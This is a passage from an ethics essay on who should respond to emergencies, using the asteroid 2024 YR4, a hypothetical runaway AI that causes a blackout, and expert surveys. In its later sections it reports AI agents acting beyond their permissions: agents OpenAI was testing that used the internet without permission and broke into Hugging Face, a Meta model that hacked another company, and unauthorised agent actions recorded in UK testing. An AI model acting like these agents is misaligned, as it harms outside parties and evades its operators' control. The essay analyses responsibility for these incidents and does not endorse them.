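The temptation to leave the work to others also depends on the task. A state that holds back in a weakest-link task lowers the result at once, but in a best-effort task, someone else may do the job anyway. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players move in turn and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot (best-effort) rule, as theory predicts. A review of *Why Cooperate?* describes a similar danger among states, whose leaders would rather let another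 country pay if it can afford to. As in the volunteer's dilemma, it helps to agree in advance on who will act.

Agreement helps less with a weakest-link task. C may accept its duty and want to perform it but still lack the laboratory it needs, and blaming C would not provide one.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An asteroid is a good test of the capacity principle because no state or company causes one. Since nobody is to blame, the duty to act has to be assigned mostly by capacity.

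Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. A month later, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) warned of a 1.3% chance that it would hit the Earth. IAWN is the International Asteroid Warning Network, a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers. The places at risk lay along a corridor that included the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records how quickly the estimate then changed:

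| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| Early February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The European Space Agency's (ESA) own estimate peaked at 2.8%, still a record for any asteroid larger than 30 metres (ESA, 2025). ESA also explained why a rise was to be expected. The asteroid's possible positions on the day can be pictured as a line 80 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. Better observations might shorten the line to 32 Earth widths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. The estimates rose because astronomers were locating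 the asteroid more precisely, but ministers who saw only the rising numbers could easily have thought that the danger was growing.

Two international groups handled the alarm. IAWN issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes the warning to every member state. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) coordinates plans for a response to objects that meet its thresholds of 50 metres in size and a 1% chance of impact within 50 years. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) traces both groups to recommendations that a UN committee endorsed in 2013. A NASA official coordinates IAWN, and ESA was chairing SMPAG when the warning went out.

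Astronomers thought in early 2025 that the asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across, so it was unclear whether it was large enough for SMPAG to act. ESA reported on 3 February that the group had decided to keep monitoring before doing anything else. This was sensible, because observations were cheap compared with a space mission and could settle the question. But after April 2025 the asteroid would be too faint to see from the ground until 2028. If the chance of impact had still been 3% in April, space agencies would have had to choose between starting work on a mission that would probably prove unnecessary and losing three of the seven years before the asteroid might hit.

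Observing asteroid 2024 YR4 also involved different kinds of task. Observatories around the world contributed measurements that together reduced the uncertainty, which is close to a total-effort task. After the asteroid had faded, there was still a small chance that it would hit the Moon, and settling whether it would took a single very powerful instrument, the James Webb Space Telescope. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that Webb's observations in February 2026 eliminated the remaining 4% chance. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, puts the diameter at about 61 metres and rules out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

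Very few agents could have deflected the asteroid if it had been on course to hit Earth. NASA showed that deflection was possible in 2022, when its DART spacecraft struck the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. No country in South America or Africa has sent a spacecraft to an asteroid, so many of the people under the corridor would have depended on foreign help. Under the capacity principle, the United States would have had the duty to carry out the main mission, and other space agencies would have had a strong reason to prepare a backup.

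International law is clearer about warning others of an asteroid than about deflecting it. In *Legal Aspects of Planetary Defence*, Marboe, Steinkogler and Soucek (2021) find several bases for a duty to inform others of an asteroid threat. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, states agree to share the results of their space activities as far as is feasible and practicable. No treaty clearly requires a particular state to launch a deflection mission, and governments have not settled who would have the mandate to launch one or whose approval they would need. A state that tried and failed might also be liable for damage, a risk it could avoid by not trying. Deflection therefore remains at most a general duty for a best-effort task, the combination most likely to tempt capable states to wait for each other.

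### Sorting the tasks in an AI emergency

Brill's runaway system creates several tasks that call for different helpers. Finding a fix is a best-effort task, because once one team has written a program that removes the copies, everybody can use it. One good team may achieve more than ten mediocre ones. Arden should try first, with a second team working separately in case Arden fails.

Installing the fix everywhere is closer to a weakest-link task, at least if one missed computer can restart the spread. Cleaning most machines still delays the spread, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the least protected one. But once Arden has a working fix, its engineers could do more good by helping a small hospital with no technical staff than by checking their own machines again.

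Paying for spare compute is a total-effort task, since an hour on a rented chip is equally useful whether a rich country or a poor one pays for it. The search for copies might need a great many chips for a few days. It may fail if the total falls below some minimum, as in the experiments where a group had to reach a target, so somebody needs to add up the offers.

### Who has compute, and what it is good for

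*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) gives two counts of data centres in the United States, one of more than 5,400 and another of 4,438. On the second count, Germany and the United Kingdom have about 500 each, China has 369 and all of Africa has about 260. A few large companies produce most of the leading language models, and advanced chipmaking depends heavily on a few sites, such as those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

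These figures are a poor measure of AI capacity. They count buildings of every size, including many that hold no AI chips, and the two American totals differ by about a thousand. Germany and the United Kingdom each rank above China in these counts, yet most of the most capable general-purpose models come from the United States and China, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A country also may not control the data centres on its soil, since a foreign company may run them. The counts show that poorer regions have little computing infrastructure, but Corvia can't use them to decide whom to call.

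Even a precise count of chips would not show who could help. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that donated hardware achieves nothing without electricity, internet connections and engineers to run it. The capacity to help is therefore itself limited by its weakest link. An agency with enough chips for ten response teams, enough power for six and enough engineers for two can support only two, however many more chips it buys.

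Even a well-staffed data centre may be unable to help much. Its owner may have promised all of its chips to customers, including hospitals that would suffer if their service stopped. Its engineers may know nothing about the control systems of power stations. They also need a model good enough for the job, and developers may restrict access to their strongest models. Hjorthen defines capacity by what an agent would achieve if it tried and did not give up. This is a better test than what the agent owns. A rival with half of Arden's chips but a team that has practised on electricity networks could help more than Arden.

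### States without a frontier developer

Most states have no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions in this position, counting the European Union as one. They considered a developer to be at the frontier if it had trained a general-purpose model with more than about 10^26 computing operations, a threshold they took from a Californian law. By outside estimates, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada were below it in July 2026.

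The rules in these jurisdictions rarely bind the developers of general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues examined provisions in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were binding law, and none outside the EU imposed a binding duty on a developer to evaluate its model. Binding duties usually apply to those who use, buy or distribute AI systems.

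That is a serious weakness in preventing dangerous models, but a lesser one in responding to an emergency. Corvia cannot order a foreign company to build a fix, but it has the authority, which Arden lacks, to make its own network operators install one. In the weakest-link part of the work, a state with no frontier developer may therefore be the only agent able to act on its own territory. To do so, it needs emergency powers to give operators binding orders, a list of whom to call, and enough technical advice to know what to order, none of which requires training a model.

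Such states can also detect problems in models they did not build. In July 2026, the United Kingdom government's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people during testing, across ten evaluation runs. Other governments could build similar testing teams if developers gave them access. However, Schwab and colleagues report that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample has the power to act on its findings. A testing team without that power can still warn a regulator or a foreign government if someone has arranged who will receive the warning and what they will do with it.

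Stauffacher suggests other ways for poorer states to gain capacity. They could take open models, which anyone may download and modify, and adapt them to local languages and needs. Neighbouring countries could also share a regional computing centre that none of them could afford alone. Neither would match Arden's best model at finding a fix, but both could help translate instructions, identify affected machines and support the engineers who install the fix. Both take years to build, so they would not be ready in time if a government started during a blackout.

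A response plan that relies on renting foreign compute could fail if the data centres are attacked. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Even an expensive local reserve of compute may therefore be worth keeping for hospitals and power stations.

### The prudent, the unprepared and the powerful

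The capacity principle can seem unfair to states that prepare. Suppose Delmar and Esk are equally wealthy neighbours of Corvia. Delmar spends $40 million on an emergency computing team, while Esk builds a stadium. When Corvia calls for help, Delmar's team can help for another $5 million, while Esk has nobody to send. Delmar ends up spending $45 million on emergency response and Esk spends nothing on it, only because Delmar prepared.

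This is unfair to Delmar. The remedy, as with states that default on their shares, is to help first and bill Esk afterwards. If Esk pays only half of the $5 million, it is still far better off than Delmar. Splitting the full $45 million equally would cost Esk $22.5 million, which may be slightly too much because Delmar's team also protected Delmar every day. But a fair bill has to include part of the cost of keeping the team ready.

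Assigning duties by capacity may also discourage governments from acquiring the capacity to help. This incentive is strongest for specialised equipment that brings its owner little benefit between emergencies. A spacecraft for deflecting asteroids has almost no other use, so a government might well leave building one to another country. Arden, however, builds powerful models because customers pay for them, and it would be unlikely to stop just to avoid a rescue every few years.

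It helps to use different tests for who should act and who should pay. During the emergency, only actual ability matters, because a laboratory that Esk could have built but didn't will not save anyone. When the costs are divided afterwards, Esk's share can reflect what it could reasonably have prepared, so that it saves no money by staying unprepared. Setting that share requires some judgment about why a country was unprepared. Esk chose a stadium, but a poor country with weak hospitals may have had no real choice, and charging it for failing to prepare would make it less able to prepare next time. If that country is the weakest link, the others should help it for their own sake as well as its own, and the same reason applies to helping a country that was merely careless.

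The objection about power is harder to answer. If the most capable actors always respond, they gain experience and control over the institutions, and everyone else learns to wait for them. They may also begin to decide whose emergency deserves attention. NASA and ESA had leading roles in the two asteroid groups because they had the expertise, but countries along the corridor of possible impact sites might reasonably want more say over a mission that could determine where an asteroid lands.

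A duty to help does not include a right to govern the state being helped. Arden can have a duty to send engineers to Corvia while Corvia keeps authority over its own networks and can ask the engineers to leave when the work is done. Hjorthen adds that states have a weaker claim to refuse if they gained their means of helping by violating other people's rights. This makes it harder for powerful states to stay away, but others still depend on them just as much.

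The dependence will last as long as the capacity stays concentrated, and for some tasks it may be wise to keep it that way. A tool that can enter any power station's computers to remove an infection could also help an attacker, and few people would want every government to have one. The skills needed to install a fix are much safer to share. Arden could reasonably owe Corvia some training after the blackout, so that Corvia's engineers can do more of the work next time.

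## Responsibility for causing or profiting from the danger

If capacity alone determines who must respond, Arden has to clean up after Brill because Arden is good at the work. Arden's directors could fairly complain that this ignores how the blackout began. Many people would expect Brill to do whatever it usefully can and pay for the rest. That expectation depends on Brill's past conduct, and an agent's past can affect its duties in several ways that are easy to confuse.

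### Causing, profiting and taint

Miller distinguishes three kinds of responsibility for harm. Agents are causally responsible if their conduct contributed to the harm, whatever they knew or intended. They are outcome responsible if the harm followed from their own choice in a way a reasonable person could have foreseen, so that they should normally bear the burden of it. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it. A driver who has an unexpected seizure and hits a parked car is only causally responsible for the damage. A careful driver who skids on an icy road is outcome responsible and owes the car's owner a repair. A driver who was reading messages owes the repair and also deserves blame.

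A state or company can also be connected to a harm in two ways that don't require having caused it. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from a harmful activity should help to pay for the damage. Historical taint, a term from Hjorthen's *Who Should Intervene?*, concerns how a state acquired its means of helping. For example, a state that built its army with money from selling arms to a brutal regime has a weaker claim to refuse when asked to use that army to stop an atrocity, even one in a country that never bought its arms. If the arms went to the regime now committing the atrocity, the state also has historical responsibility, because its past conduct contributed to the present danger.

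In Corvia's blackout, these connections could point to five different agents:

| Connection | Agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | A network technician | Installed the update, as her instructions required |
| Outcome responsibility | Brill | Chose to sell software that controls power networks, and tested it with normal care |
| Moral responsibility | Fenn, a testing firm | Certified the update without running the tests |
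| Benefit | A smelter in Esk | Bought cheap electricity for years because Brill's system cut costs |
| Historical taint | Arden | Built its data centres with money from selling surveillance software to a government that jailed its critics |

The connections can also overlap. Fenn shares outcome responsibility with Brill, and Brill would deserve blame too if it had known that Fenn's certificates were worthless.

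They also support different demands. The technician owes little more than an honest account of what she did. Brill and Fenn owe Corvia a remedy. If the smelter owes anything, it should owe no more than it gained. If it saved $2 million on electricity, a $5 million bill would leave it worse off than if Brill had never existed, even though the smelter did nothing wrong.

Arden's case is the strangest because it wronged the jailed critics, not the Corvians. Hjorthen's principle only prevents Arden from objecting that its resources are its own to use as it likes; it doesn't establish that Arden owes Corvia compensation. The critics could reply that they have a better claim to those resources than Corvia. This is a good objection to giving Corvia money, but a weaker one to lending it some engineers for a week, because Arden could still compensate the critics.

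### Cleaning up one's own mess

Shue (1999), in *Global environment and international inequality*, starts from the rule, which parents everywhere teach their children, that people should clean up their own mess. He argues that people who know they will have to clean up have a reason to avoid messes that do more harm than good. He also argues that the rule is fair, because someone who keeps the benefits of an activity while imposing its harms on others without their consent takes unfair advantage of them. They may then demand that he carry extra burdens in future, at least large enough to cancel that advantage. Shue applies this to rich countries, whose industries had damaged the ozone layer and warmed the climate. Everyone suffered the damage, but those countries kept most of the wealth.

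The polluter-pays principle, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, adopted in 1974, is weaker than Shue's principle. On Shue's reading, it only requires prices to include the costs of pollution from now on. Suppose Brill had saved $10 million a year for three years by skipping tests that protect the public. The polluter-pays principle would require Brill to spend $10 million a year on tests in future, while Shue's would also require it to give up at least the $30 million it had already saved.

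Neither amount would be enough if the blackout cost $3 billion. Cancelling an unfair advantage is a sensible minimum for climate change, where polluters gained a great deal over a long period, but it is too little when a small saving leads to an enormous loss. In such accidents, the damage is a better measure of what the agent owes. Shue seems to allow for this, since he also says it is fair to hold polluters responsible for the damage they have done.

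*Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* (2011) argues that an agent may not pay for damage instead of preventing it. Fair shares should determine how much each country may emit, while the cost of protecting people from the resulting harm should follow responsibility for causing it. A country that fails to cut its emissions therefore owes more towards protection, but it may not pay for protection in place of the cuts, because the two would benefit different people. For the same reason, a generous relief fund would not entitle Brill to skip its tests.

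### Objections to making the cause pay

Some object that poor countries also benefited from industry, through medicines and technology. Shue replies that they mostly paid for these things, often by going into debt. Corvia could say the same about the cheap electricity it bought from Brill's customers.

A more serious objection is that some polluters, such as the owners of early coal-burning factories, could not have known that carbon dioxide would warm the climate. Shue accepts that it would be unfair to punish them, for example by charging double or triple damages, but thinks it fair to hold them responsible for the damage itself. Someone who breaks something, even by accident, and expects another person to clean it up is treating that person as a servant. By contrast, *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change* would hold countries responsible only for the climate change they culpably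 cause.

A reasonable argument for making Brill pay, even if it was blameless, is that it chose a risky business and kept the profits, while the Corvians in the dark had no say. This argument is convincing when somebody in the business could have foreseen the harm in broad outline. It is less convincing when nobody could have imagined the harm, because sharing the loss widely then seems fairer than ruining one unlucky company. Even when harm is foreseeable, ignorance can excuse an agent from blame, but only if the agent made a reasonable effort to find out.

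Shue gives two reasons why industrial states are still responsible for climate change even when the people who did wrong are dead. These states went on emitting long after they could plead ignorance, and their present citizens still benefit from what earlier generations built. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect far better nutrition, schooling and medical care than one born in Bangladesh that year, largely because Belgium had industrialised. Hjorthen is more cautious. If a state's duties are really the duties of its individual citizens, nobody can be held historically responsible once the wrongdoers have died. But historical taint still applies after their deaths, because it attaches to resources rather than people. AI companies raise a different version of this problem, because a young company can go bankrupt within months of an accident while everyone who worked there is still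 alive.

Causes can also be too complex to trace. Hjorthen grants that establishing them takes time, but thinks some cases are clear enough. For example, there is reason to believe that Belgian colonial rule worsened or even created the conflict that led to the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Where causes are hard to trace, McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, suggests using ability to pay as a proxy for historical responsibility. This is plausible where countries grew rich through the same industries that caused the warming. It would be a poor rule for Corvia's blackout because it would make Arden pay.

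The philosopher Cécile Fabre noticed a paradox in asking wrongdoers to intervene against atrocities. The more responsible a state is for the violence, the weaker the case for sending its troops, because the local population is more likely to resist them. Hjorthen replies that there is little research on how often this happens. Some local people may also think that those responsible should bear the burden.

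The paradox could arise in Corvia even though the work is on computers, because network operators might well refuse to install an emergency patch from Brill, whose last update caused the blackout. But an agent that is a bad choice for one task may be indispensable for another. Brill could hand over its designs and pay the costs, Arden could write the patch, and Corvia's own regulator could distribute it. The paradox is therefore a reason to divide the work carefully, and it does not excuse Brill from contributing. Whether Brill should ever do work that Arden would do better depends on how much responsibility matters relative to effectiveness.

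### Responsibility for a risk before any harm

Most arguments about climate change are about damage that has already begun, but an AI developer can expose people to serious danger for months before any harm occurs, and often none will. Suppose two companies each run a test with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. One test causes no damage and the other causes the full loss. Both companies imposed an expected loss of $100 million on strangers, so they are equally to blame for taking the risk, although only one has damage to repair.

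Each company, including the lucky one, had a duty to watch its test, keep the ability to stop it, and make sure that outsiders could reach someone with the authority to do so. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, compares frontier developers to people who keep wild animals. The law often makes such keepers pay for damage without proof of carelessness, because keeping wild animals is dangerous even with reasonable care. The comparison also applies to duties before an accident, since someone who keeps a tiger has to check the fence before the tiger gets out.

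Several parties may share responsibility for the danger an AI model creates. The developer trains the model and decides how thoroughly to test it. Someone, usually the developer but possibly a thief, may then release the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Others can then run the model on their own machines, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. A deployer builds the model into a product and decides what the model can control. A user gives it instructions. The host state, where the developer or its data centre is based, decides what the law allows and whether anybody inspects the work. A state that only failed to regulate contributes less directly to the harm than a company that released the model, but its responsibility grows if it knew of the danger and could have stopped it.

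In practice, even more parties may be involved. After one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test in 2026, Meta said that an outside evaluator, Irregular, had mistakenly given the model internet access. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that, in the United States, the model's creator would be the most obvious target of a lawsuit, but victims might also sue the deployer or the company whose defences failed. The defendants could then make claims against each other, just as a shop that sold a faulty product may make a claim against the manufacturer.

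### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries how they would divide responsibility among these parties. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 risks, including cyberattacks, false information and unemployment. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

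For each risk, the experts scored seven types of actor from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to it and their responsibility for addressing it. Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability, and users were about as vulnerable. Providers of compute, cloud services and data were among the least vulnerable, usually scoring 2. Saeri and colleagues worry that those with the most responsibility have too little reason to act, because much of the harm would fall on other people.

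These scores do not show which kind of responsibility the experts had in mind, because the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and experts gave a single number for all three. An expert might therefore give Brill a 4 for causing the danger and Arden a 4 for being able to end it. The survey also grouped suppliers of data with suppliers of compute as infrastructure providers, so the score for that category is weak evidence of what the owner of a large data centre should do.

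Expert opinion can't settle who ought to act, though it can show which actors have the skills to reduce a risk and which ones others in the field expect to act. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreements over responsibility as largely moral. Their panel was also partly self-selected, and 79% of its members were from Europe or North America. Still, the panel's agreement about developers makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have expected it to take charge. The survey was mostly about managing risks, so its results may not apply to an emergency that has already started.

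### Dividing responsibility into shares

A court dividing damages among several parties has to assign each a percentage, based on something such as how careless the party was, how much control it had or how much it stood to gain. A survey score of 5 does not provide a percentage, and neither does causation alone. If an accident would not have happened without the developer, the deployer and the user, it makes no sense to say that one of them supplied 60% of the cause.

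Suppose a court holds the developer 60% responsible for an accident that cost its victims $1 billion, the deployer 25% and the user, a large company, 15%. The developer is insolvent and can pay nothing. Under separate liability, each party owes only its own share, whereas under joint liability, the victims can claim the whole loss from any party that can pay, and that party can seek contributions from the others.

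| Situation | Developer pays | Deployer pays | User pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $600m | $250m | $150m | $0 |
| Developer insolvent, separate liability | $0 | $250m | $150m | $600m |
| Developer insolvent, joint liability | $0 | $625m | $375m | $0 |

The last row assumes that the deployer and the user split the missing $600 million in proportion to their shares, 25 to 15. Each then pays two and a half times what it would have paid if the developer were solvent.

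Joint liability is hard on the user, but under separate liability the victims bear $600 million of the loss, although they are responsible for none of it. The choice resembles the earlier dispute about whether states must cover the shares of others that fail to do their part. The case for doing so is stronger here because the deployer and the user helped to cause the harm. Joint liability also gives a deployer a reason to check, before buying a developer's model, that the developer could pay for an accident.

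Joint liability is less attractive when the party that can pay had only a tiny share of the responsibility. If a hospital was 1% responsible for $1 billion in damage and everyone else responsible is bankrupt, making it pay the full amount would close it and harm its patients. A court could reasonably cap what such a party owes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was far from a global catastrophe, but it is a useful test case because OpenAI did not know for several days that it was responsible. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

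| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to suspicious activity by agents, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and later resumed testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
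| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |

Hugging Face, the victim, contained the attack on its own systems. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun a forensic investigation by the time the two companies' security teams spoke. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. But only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. By its own account, the agents spent 13 to 19 July attacking OpenAI's internal networks.

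Hugging Face and OpenAI both investigated the hack, and the security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study how AI systems behave, published an independent analysis on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

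OpenAI's causal responsibility began with the attack, but it could not guide the company before 20 July, because OpenAI was unaware of its connection to the attack. Afterwards, that responsibility gave Hugging Face a reason to ask OpenAI, rather than another developer, for help and information.

Outcome responsibility required more because it arose from the decision to run the tests. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could attack computer systems, so harm of roughly this kind was foreseeable even if the details were not. It therefore had to watch the agents closely and be ready to stop them. On 16 July, OpenAI and every other company then testing similar agents had good reason to check their own records, because few companies could have been responsible and each could search its own logs far more easily than Hugging Face could search everyone's. OpenAI says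 an internal alert three days later led to its discovery.

The law does not yet treat AI agents this way. Weil notes that if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a work exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained that employee carefully. AI agents are not legally employees, so a claimant would probably have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public-interest group that sued the company in September argued that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

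Whether OpenAI was morally responsible depends on whether its ignorance was excusable. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Weil wrote that relaxing the safeguards was not clearly unreasonable, given what the company knew and the value of such tests. Later news of missed warnings strengthens the case for blame, though mainly for the company's monitoring. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise the significance of what another team had seen in May. This may excuse those leaders, but it is a weak excuse for the company, which is responsible for passing warnings between its teams. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The alert of 27 June is harder to excuse than an ambiguous sign that looks obvious only in hindsight, because staff traced it to the agents and let the test continue.

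All of these warnings came before the period that METR and Redwood examined, so the public knows about them mainly from OpenAI, though a court may learn more. According to Grande's *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (2026), California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November, and the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A problem that every laboratory has identified is one that OpenAI could have foreseen, though the reply might show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals. Ignorance will be a weaker defence in future. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan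 Calo says that now that such incidents have begun to happen, it should not be hard to prove that a similar one was foreseeable.

Benefiting from dangerous research did not require OpenAI to do anything in particular before 20 July, although a company that expects to profit from such research has a reason to set money aside for accidents. Profit became relevant when California sued. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. Those profits may be hard to calculate because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

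Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that he instead asked the company for full records of what the agents did and $100 million of compute for researchers and developers to build better defences. The compute would go beyond compensation, because it would mostly benefit people the agents never attacked. It makes more sense as payment for the risk that such tests impose on everyone, but then other companies running similar tests should contribute too.

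Historical taint concerns how OpenAI acquired its money and computers. It would have made no difference before 20 July, and it would have weakened the company's claim to refuse help just as much if the agents had belonged to a rival.

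## Combining effectiveness, responsibility and fairness

A rule for dividing the duty in Corvia has to combine the reasons for calling on Arden with those for calling on Brill, and the answer depends partly on where the reasoning starts.

### Averting the harm or sharing the burden

Caney (2014), in *Two Kinds of Climate Justice*, distinguishes two starting points. Burden-sharing justice starts with the agents who owe something and asks how they should divide the burden fairly, so an agent that does its fair share has done its duty. Harm avoidance starts with the harm that must be prevented and works back to who has to do what.

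Someone who started by dividing the burdens might decide that Brill owes 70% of the response in Corvia, the careless testing firm 20% and everyone else 10%. That may be fair, but Brill's staff do not understand what they have released, so most of the work would go undone. Someone who started with the harm would work backwards from restoring the power and assign each step to a particular agent. Every network operator has to install a fix before the power can return. Before that, a team has to write the fix and a regulator has to order the operators to install it. Arden has the best team to write it, but that team needs Brill's designs.

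Working back also shows that some agents have a duty to make others do their part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* calls these duties second-order responsibilities. If Arden refuses to help, its home government might have a second-order responsibility to compel it. Some second-order responsibilities are negative duties not to obstruct others. Brill's lawyers would breach such a duty if they withheld the designs to protect trade secrets.

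Early writers on climate justice mostly discussed burden-sharing. Zellentin, in *Climate change and international ethics*, reports that Caney and Shue turned to preventing harm after a UN scientific assessment showed how quickly emissions had to fall. Fairness still mattered to them, but for the time being it mattered less than ensuring that the total effort was enough, which is just as urgent from the start of an emergency.

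The two starting points conflict most clearly when someone fails to do their duty. *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney, 2016) argues that a just division of duties protects the victims, demands no more in total than their protection requires, and shares the burden justly. When someone fails to do their part, either the victims are not fully protected or others must do more than their fair share.

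Asking others to take up the slack is one of six responses Caney lists. The others are to settle for a less ambitious target, to let responders impose harms on third parties that would normally be wrong, to let victims impose burdens on the defaulters, to give up other ideals such as preserving a beautiful valley, and to change incentives so that fewer agents default in future. For example, Corvia could harm third parties by cutting off a healthy district to isolate the copies, or burden a defaulting Brill by seizing the servers it owns on Corvia's territory. Caney thinks no single response is right for every agent. A wealthy American might have to cut her emissions further when others default, but it would be implausible to ask this of a Bangladeshi villager.

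Several plans may protect the victims equally well, so harm avoidance alone can't always determine which to choose. If Arden alone, Calder alone or both together could restore the power by Thursday, the choice must depend on fairness. The main theories of who should respond differ on how early in the decision fairness may be considered.

### Three ways to combine the grounds

Miller combines all the grounds in his connection theory, which identifies six ways in which an agent can be connected to people in need. These are capacity, benefit, the three kinds of responsibility for harm, and community, which covers ties such as a shared nationality, religion or history. None has automatic priority, so when several agents are connected to the victims, we have to judge which connections are strongest in the particular case. *Who Should Intervene?* questions the community connection, because ties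 between states may rarely be close enough to create a special duty.

James Pattison developed his theory for military intervention against mass atrocities. In *Legitimacy and Humanitarian Intervention*, he asks whether the United Nations, NATO, a regional organisation, a state or somebody else should intervene. He works out which qualities of an intervener matter morally and then how much each one matters. In his later account, which Hjorthen describes, three qualities together determine how legitimate an intervener is. The most important is effectiveness, without which no intervener can be legitimate. The other two are whether the intervener represents the opinions of its own citizens and of the people it wants to help, and whether it is likely to obey the moral rules for conduct in war.

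Any intervener with enough legitimacy has a right to act, but only the most legitimate one has a duty to do so. The theory could also apply to Corvia, where Arden's legitimacy would depend mostly on whether it could remove the copies. It would also depend on whether Corvians wanted its help and whether its engineers would stay out of systems they had no permission to enter.

Hjorthen instead asks how strong a claim each state has to refuse, and assigns stronger duties to states with weaker claims. A state might say that it can't help, that helping would require too great a sacrifice, that its resources are its own, or that others should do their part. Barack Obama made the last kind of claim in 2011 when he said that the burden of acting in Libya should not be America's alone.

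Hjorthen puts ability first because the most able states can do the most good. Other considerations matter only between states in a "functional tie", meaning that choosing one over another would make no difference to the victims. Cost, historical responsibility and historical taint can then break the tie. None of these always outweighs the others, though Hjorthen gives historical responsibility more weight than taint. Other things being equal, a state that is twice as able should do twice as much, and as many states should take part as possible without making the response less effective.

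### One emergency under three theories

Suppose responding to a danger takes 60 units of work. States A and B can each supply 60 units, and state C can supply 20. B caused the danger. All three are equally fast and have the same cost per unit. On Pattison's scale, A scores 80 out of 100 and B scores 79, because B is slightly less popular with the people in danger. C scores 65, which is enough to give it a right to help.

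On Miller's theory, B is the natural choice because it has as much capacity as A and is also responsible for the danger. But the theory leaves open whether B has to supply all 60 units, since Miller allows several agents to be responsible together.

On Pattison's theory, A must supply all 60 units. This holds even though B caused the danger, because Pattison thinks making up for past wrongs matters far less than ending suffering on such a scale. B and C may owe other help, such as money or equipment, but the theory doesn't specify how much.

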